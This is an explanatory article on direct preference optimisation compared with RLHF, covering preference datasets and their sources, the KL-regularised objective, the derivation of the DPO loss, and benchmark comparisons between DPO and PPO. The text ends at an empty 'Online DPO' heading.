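# Learning from good and bad examples from many sources, compared with direct preference optimisation

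## What are good and bad examples, and where do they come from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Developers use it late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. Multi-source training uses example answers from more than one source, such as people, the model in training and other models. Developers can combine the two, but DPO also works with answers from a single model, and other methods can also train on answers from many models.

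### Answers as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) writes the model as a distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

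Such products shrink quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For the three-token answer, the log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. An answer with a probability of 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less likely answers have more negative log-probabilities.

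Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to learn from a good example. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in the standard form:

loss = − Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the example answer. The loss is the answer's negative log-probability. It is 1.02 for the three-token answer and falls towards zero as the model's probability of giving that answer approaches 1.

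This formula does not account for whether the answer is good. Training raises the probability of whatever answer the developer supplies, so a wrong answer in the data teaches the model to give it. Reversing the sign for bad answers would lower their probability, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by pushing a bad answer's probability closer to zero. The reversed loss also does not specify which answers should gain the probability that the bad one loses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another workaround, conditional SFT, which marks each example as good or bad and asks for the good kind when the model is in use. The model still learns to imitate the bad answers when given the bad marker.

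### Pairs, single labels and rankings

Most methods that learn from bad examples start from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response might be "Canberra" and the rejected one "Sydney". "Chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the other one, so both responses can be poor or both can be excellent.

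In other data, each answer has its own label, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, needs only this kind of label. A developer can split n preference pairs into 2n labelled answers for KTO, but this changes what the labels mean, because the weaker of two excellent answers is now labelled undesirable. Individually labelled answers often can't be turned into pairs, because an answer with a thumbs-up may have no other answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

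A ranking orders three or more answers. Ranking four answers without ties gives six pairs, and if the judge gave scores, the developer also knows how large the gap is between the answers in each pair. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists variants of DPO for ranked lists, single labels, and feedback on individual steps or tokens.

### The reference model and KL divergence

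A model that chases preferences without restraint can lose abilities it had before, including the ability to write grammatical text. To limit the damage, developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the version that came out of SFT, and discourage the policy from straying far from it. This copy is the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

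The sum is over all possible answers, and π_ref is the reference model. The result measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to give an answer, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the policy's answers.

Suppose the reference model names Canberra as Australia's capital 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. After some training, the policy names them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The three terms of the sum are 0.376, −0.147 and −0.035, so the divergence is about 0.19. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. If training had pushed Canberra to 99% and split the rest evenly between the other two, it would be 0.64.

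The divergence is much larger when a policy favours answers that the reference model almost never gives. For example, the reference model might produce a particular string of nonsense one time in a million. A policy that produced it half the time, and otherwise kept to the old proportions, would have a divergence of about 6.2, nearly ten times that of the policy that had become almost certain of Canberra. A setting called beta controls how much weight the divergence has relative to the preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the divergence is an explicit penalty, while DPO builds the comparison with the reference model into its loss.

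### Writer, judge and loss

Anyone who assembles this kind of training makes three decisions, and the vocabulary of the field tends to run them together.

| Decision | Some of the options | Terms that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers? | People; the policy; one other model; a pool of models | Multi-source, on-policy, off-policy |
| Who or what judges them? | Paid workers; users; a language model; a reward model; a fixed rule | Human feedback, AI feedback |
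| Which loss learns from them? | SFT; a reward model followed by PPO; DPO; KTO | DPO |

A reward model scores answers to predict a judge's preferences. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that most early RLHF used. The name RLHF covers two rows of the table, since "human feedback" describes the judge and "reinforcement learning" describes the way of learning.

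Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, treat generating answers and labelling preferences as separate steps. Experiments can also isolate the choice of training method. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained the same starting model on one dataset with DPO, with six other preference losses, and with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Li and Khashabi instead kept DPO and changed where the answers came from.

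Li and Khashabi compare on-policy and off-policy data. They call an answer on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or from the SFT checkpoint where training began, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally use a stricter definition, under which only answers from the current version of the policy are on-policy, so answers from the starting checkpoint are off-policy.

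Data from a single source is not necessarily on-policy. Answers from one Anthropic model are always single-source, but they are on-policy only for a developer who is training that model. For someone training a Llama model, they are as off-policy as answers from a mixture of seventeen other models. An experiment that replaces a model's own answers with those of a pool therefore changes both the number of writers and how much the answers differ from what the model being trained would write.

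The judge matters too, and no judge is perfectly reliable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Yet when the order of two very similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. The paper also found that language-model judges could favour a longer answer even when the extra length added no information.

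### The datasets

**HH-RLHF** is Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. They picked the better reply in the helpfulness task. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which is therefore the one to reject in safety training.

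One model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote roughly 86% of the replies in HH-RLHF, apart from a very small share that Bai and colleagues attribute to smaller models, though researchers often describe the whole dataset as its work. Anthropic had trained this model to behave as though its prompt contained many helpful, honest and harmless dialogues. It wrote the replies in the base portion, which holds 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For a further 54,000 comparisons, it produced several replies, most often 16, and a preference model selected among them. The last 22,000 came from a succession of models that had already been through RLHF. The judgements were noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

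**UltraFeedback** (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and collected 255,864 answers to them, using four models drawn at random for each instruction from a pool of 17. The pool contained three commercial systems (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten models from the family built on Meta's LLaMA, and four other open models. GPT-4 saw all four answers to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores produced 340,025 comparison pairs. Six pairs for every instruction would have made nearly 384,000; ties probably account for most of the shortfall.

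Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same series in the pool so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and style would not indicate quality. A weakness of their design is that GPT-4 both writes answers and judges them. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 favour its own answers by about ten percentage points more than people did, though they had too little data to call this a bias. UltraFeedback can be used with different losses. Cui and colleagues used it to train a reward model and then ran PPO, whereas Li and Khashabi used its prompts and answers for DPO. More recent pools are larger. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

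**Chatbot Arena** began in 2023 as a public website for ranking models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. The often-cited figure of 20 models covers only one early release. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that this release had 33,000 conversations in 96 languages from 13,383 users. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) counts more than 50 models and around 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over three million votes.

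According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can vote for either of two models, for a tie or for "both are bad". Only a vote for one of the models gives a preference pair. A method such as KTO can still use a "both are bad" vote by treating both answers as undesirable, but ordinary DPO cannot, because it needs a chosen response.

The Arena's questions and votes come from people, but models write the answers. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, people write the answers too, and both responses are comments by Reddit users. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes than the other comment and has not been visible for longer, since older comments have had more time to collect votes.

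**Strong-over-weak pairs** need no judge. The developer takes one answer from a capable model and one from a weaker model, and always labels the capable model's answer as chosen. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, which Wang and colleagues cite as an example, prefers GPT-4's answers to LLaMA-13B's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, applied the rule to much smaller models, preferring answers from a model with 3 billion parameters to those from a model in the same family with 1.5 billion. This saves the cost of a judge. In the recipe they were simplifying, from the open model Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored answers to 271,000 prompts at a cost of about $10,000. However, some labels are wrong, because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

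With a fixed pair of writers, unlike a pool, the writer's identity determines the label, so any habit that distinguishes the two models helps to predict which answer is "good". In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show that the accuracy of guessing the label from one habit alone is ½ plus half the difference in how often the two models show it. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the weaker in 30%, bullet points alone identify the good answer 70% of the time. More data from the same two models will not reduce that figure.

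Developers now combine these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO dataset of 200,000 prompts for its reasoning model. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and the weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The dataset for the ordinary chat model has 259,922 prompts and mixes several kinds of data. Blank and colleagues divide it, in round numbers, into 125,000 pairs that likewise prefer a strong model's response to a weak model's, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 open models with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

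## How does DPO differ from RLHF?

RLHF and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, and both aim to make the policy favour better answers without moving far from the reference model. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then have the policy write new answers and learn from their scores. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO's loss from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

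### The stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard pipeline. The first step was SFT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the policy on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

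The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Fitting it to comparisons requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score, or reward, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer with a lead of one point wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points 95%. Training reduces the negative log-probability of the judges' choices:

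loss = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The chosen response is y_w (for "win") and the rejected one is y_l (for "lose"). DPO depends on the fact that only the difference between their scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing.

OpenAI kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training, because the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled into one large dataset. OpenAI also used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even for a policy of 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

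In the last stage, the policy πθ (θ stands for its parameters) should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(πθ ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over answers that the policy itself writes. For each prompt, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one, limiting how far the policy can move in one update. The expectation comes from another network, the critic, which predicts the reward from the text so far. Then the policy writes more answers, and this continues throughout training.

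According to Xiao and colleagues, RLHF has to load four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The policy and the critic need extra memory because both are being trained.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts by asking which policy would be best if the reward were already known. For each prompt, the answer is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

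The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the proof line by line. After rearrangement, the RLHF objective for one prompt becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(πθ ‖ π*)

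The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

Suppose the reference model names Canberra as Australia's capital 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. Canberra has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and beta is 1. Canberra's 0.5 becomes 0.5 × e = 1.359, while the others stay at 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing each by the total, Z = 1.859, gives Canberra 73.1%, Sydney 21.5% and Melbourne 5.4%. Sydney is still four times as likely as Melbourne, because their rewards are equal. With beta at 0.5, Canberra would reach 88%.

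For a real language model, nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens. PPO avoids the sum by moving towards the optimum through sampling. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

In the example, Canberra's log-ratio is log(0.731 / 0.5) = 0.38 and Sydney's is log(0.215 / 0.4) = −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

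The unknown term β · log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels when the formula compares Canberra with Sydney: 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, the correct difference, with no need for Z. Replacing π* with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss = − log σ( β · log [πθ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [πθ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

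The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β · log(πθ / π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. They prove, under mild assumptions, that it can still represent any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe. This is because any reward function differs from some implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

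### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training changes the parameters. For one pair, it is

∇loss = − β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇ log πθ(y_w | x) − ∇ log πθ(y_l | x)]

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in square brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is the weight on the pair. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong order, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have more influence.

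The table shows one pair of answers, with beta set to 0.1. An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the reference model's. The margin is beta times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
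| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. In the second row, the chosen response is 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. In the third row, the chosen response is 63% less likely than at the start, but the loss is the same as in the second row because the log-ratios are still five apart. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, and in practice this often happens.

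Simply reversing the SFT loss for bad answers would damage the model. The weight also limits this damage, because it weakens the push on a bad answer as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

Beta determines how far the policy has to move before the training weight on a pair of responses becomes small. With beta at 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses must be about 29 apart before the weight falls below 0.05. With beta at 0.5, they need to be only about six apart. A higher beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

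DPO never entirely stops pushing to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so the chosen response appears to win 100% of the time, and the sigmoid reaches 1 only when the margin is infinite. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the predicted preferences of ordinary reward models can also drift towards certainty. DPO lacks the later stage in which RLHF's KL penalty restrains the policy. Lambert recalls that DPO took some months to catch on, while developers worked out the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates.

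### When the two methods have the same optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under three idealised conditions: optimisation is exact, the reward model can express the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, and the policy can represent the optimum. For this shared policy to be the one people would prefer, the Bradley-Terry model must also describe their choices, and the data must cover the answers that matter.

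According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single score determines them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that comparisons are independent of one another, with no effects from particular judges. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

Pooling several people's judgements can produce circular preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. If each comparison is equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference in each pair, when the true figure is 67%. The optimal policy is then the unchanged reference model.

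RLHF and DPO both fail here, though they can still agree with each other because they fit the same Bradley-Terry formula. RLHF can avoid the problem because PPO can use a reward from any source. For code, the reward can be whether a program passes its tests, which requires no preference model. Standard DPO can't do this because the formula is built into its loss.

A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the DPO loss may leave the rest almost unconstrained. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset has one pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B's probability is zero and A's is not, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% also minimises the loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy,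 because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, and C's is zero.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were missing from the preference data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of such responses low, even though its reward model also overrated some of them.

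The contrast is less clear-cut for real language models because they give almost every answer at least a tiny probability. A comparison of A with B does not determine C's score, so a reward model can overrate C too, and PPO can then exploit the error. Swamy and colleagues accordingly find that their equivalence holds whatever the data cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *The Importance of Online Data* because they assume that rewards are bounded and that RLHF can control the KL divergence. They prove that DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, while for RLHF the data need to cover only policies close to the reference model.

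The closed-form optimum of RLHF helps to explain the difference. If the highest and lowest rewards are R points apart, the optimal policy can make an answer at most exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. This limit may be loose, since it is about 22,000 when R is 1 and β is 0.1. But DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, and Song and colleagues show that a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite.

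Measuring that divergence requires answers from the current policy. PPO generates these throughout training, whereas DPO uses only the answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and a KL penalty to newly generated answers, which need no labels.

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy is rich enough to give any probability to any answer independently of the others. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others too. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that this can make DPO go wrong even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

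Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

If nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ, because the first answer is better. With beta at 2, θ settles near 0.5. The probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward drops to about 1.88. RLHF with the correct rewards would lower θ instead, since its objective depends on the average over all three answers. In DPO, how often each comparison appears in the dataset affects which errors the policy makes, so a developer could get a different policy by collecting more of one kind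 of pair.

RLHF has a corresponding weakness if its reward model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the cases with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

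They tested this on GPT-2 Large, a small model with 774 million parameters, and used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the source of the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and restricted the reward model by training only its final block and output layer. RLHF did better with the restricted policy and DPO did better with the restricted reward model, as the theory predicts. The experiment used an online version of DPO, which collects new answers from the policy during training.

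### Learning a reward from limited data

Even when RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, one may need more data than the other to get close to it. RLHF's reward model only has to score the finished answer. Shi and colleagues point out that a DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how promising the possible continuations are. This depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so the policy may need to be complicated even when the reward is simple.

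In one constructed task, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k · log d / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, reward models learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

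Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary and implicit reward models using the same starting models, data and loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over the answer's exact tokens, so raising it for one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

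Razin and colleagues trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. The ordinary reward models usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers more accurately than the implicit rewards did. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit rewards were as accurate or better.

Razin and colleagues found that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. They used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, although its language model could not produce a single correct route. A DPO model can therefore rank its training pairs almost perfectly and still be unable to give the right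 answer. The result is also evidence against the idea that implicit rewards are weak because the same model has to write good answers as well as recognise them.

### Practical differences

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Preference pairs |
| Sampling | The policy writes new answers throughout | None during training |
| Reward model | A separate network that can score any new answer | Implicit in the policy and the reference model |
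| Cost | Four models in memory, plus the time to write answers | Two models in memory, or one with stored reference probabilities |
| Answers from other writers | Can train the reward model, but PPO trains the policy on its own answers | Can train the policy directly |

DPO can train with only one model in memory because its dataset is fixed. A developer can run the reference model over every answer once, store the log-probabilities and then unload the model. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use. PPO cannot compute these log-probabilities in advance because the policy generates its answers during training.

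The fixed dataset also makes DPO convenient for multi-source training. The loss uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a text, whoever wrote it. Hugging Face's trainer takes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but no information about who wrote them. In RLHF, answers from people or other models can affect the policy only through the reward model, unless the developer also uses them for SFT.

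The DPO recipe assumes that the reference model wrote both answers in each pair. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. They did this with HH-RLHF, starting from Pythia-2.8B, an open model that had not written the data. This brings the reference model closer to the answers in the dataset but cannot make it identical to the model that wrote them.

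DPO can widen the margin between two answers in a pair even if the policy would almost never give either one. Any effect on the policy's usual answers is indirect, through shared parameters. Lambert describes two approaches. Tülu 3's developers included some of the model's own answers in a larger pool. SmolLM 3's developers relied on the contrast between a strong and a weak Qwen3 model, the same pairing used for Olmo 3.

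## Does DPO work as well as RLHF?

When trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO usually does slightly worse than PPO on broad tests and sometimes much worse on programming. Much of the gap seems to arise because PPO keeps training on new answers generated by its policy. When DPO also trains on new answers, it performs nearly as well as reinforcement learning and sometimes matches it.

### The early results

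Rafailov and colleagues' first results favoured DPO. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's about 57%. The test covered only one task and one implementation of PPO, which is hard to tune.

Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 how much PPO's results depend on tuning. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five programs passed its tests. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. A basic PPO run cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than expected, brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to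 44.4%. Iterative DPO, which collects new answers between rounds of training, reached 34.2%, about 16 points above the basic PPO run and 10 points below the tuned one.

Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, in which DPO can put 90% of the probability on an answer missing from the data, shows only that the loss allows such a policy. To see how real models behave, they trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They scored the results with separate models. The helpfulness scores below are relative to an existing model, Beaver.

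| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO with pairs of two unsafe answers removed | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO with pairs of two safe answers removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
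| PPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model and the choice of pairs. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe made the model safer but less helpful, as expected, since those pairs taught helpfulness. Iterative DPO, which used a reward model to label the policy's new answers, matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

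In GPT-4 evaluations on HH-RLHF, the PPO model's answer won 42% of comparisons, the DPO model's won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36% of wins to 28%. Both PPO and DPO beat RRHF, a method that learns from ranked answers.

The most striking result came from CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems. PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while iterative DPO cut it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to zero. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO learned from the test results of programs the policy wrote. PPO also had a nearly perfect reward, which RLHF from human preferences never has.

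### How much comes from the data?

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two algorithms on the same preference pairs. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had been through SFT and averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and used prompts from the same dataset.

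| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, by an average of 0.7 points. Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. With the best dataset, DPO gained 4.2 points over the starting model, and switching to PPO added 1.2 more. The datasets differ in their prompts, writers, judges and size, so we can't tell from this range which of these matters most.

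PPO's advantage also varied by skill. It led in coding with all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. It led in safety by an average of 2.3 points, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. DPO was 2.5 points ahead on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through mathematical problems step by step, which may explain some of their advantage in reasoning.

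Lambert similarly concludes from several such comparisons that DPO performs slightly worse, but that the data often matter far more than the algorithm. DPO also lets developers test new data quickly, which may help them more than a small advantage from PPO.

### Why might reinforcement learning do better?

One possible reason is that PPO trains on fresh samples. As a DPO policy changes, its answers drift from those in the dataset, so it learns less from the old pairs about the mistakes it now makes. Lambert notes that when DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, that probability may shift to answers the dataset doesn't cover. PPO would sample some of these answers and score them.

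Fresh samples are useful only if something can judge them, so another possible reason RLHF might outperform DPO is that a reward model generalises to answers nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53 to 58, but raised its average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6.

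Swamy and colleagues point out that, in theory, it isn't obvious why a reward model or samples from the policy should help. A reward model learns about preferences only from the pairs, so it can't hold more information about them than the pairs do, and samples from the policy add none. They trained Pythia models to summarise text, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training so that the optimiser would be the same. They present evidence that three explanations are each insufficient on their own to account for why online training does better: that it keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that sampling makes the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. They do not rule out some contribution from each.

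They favour the explanation that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a few simple rules, while solving it takes a search. If a simple rule accounts for people's preferences, a reward model may learn it from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies that fit the pairs, including many that fit them for complicated reasons. If this explanation is right, the gap between RLHF and DPO should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

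Razin and colleagues' route puzzle complicates the argument. In it, a model trained using DPO's implicit reward learned to recognise correct routes that it couldn't write. But DPO has no later stage that uses this ability to improve the policy's answers.

### Online DPO

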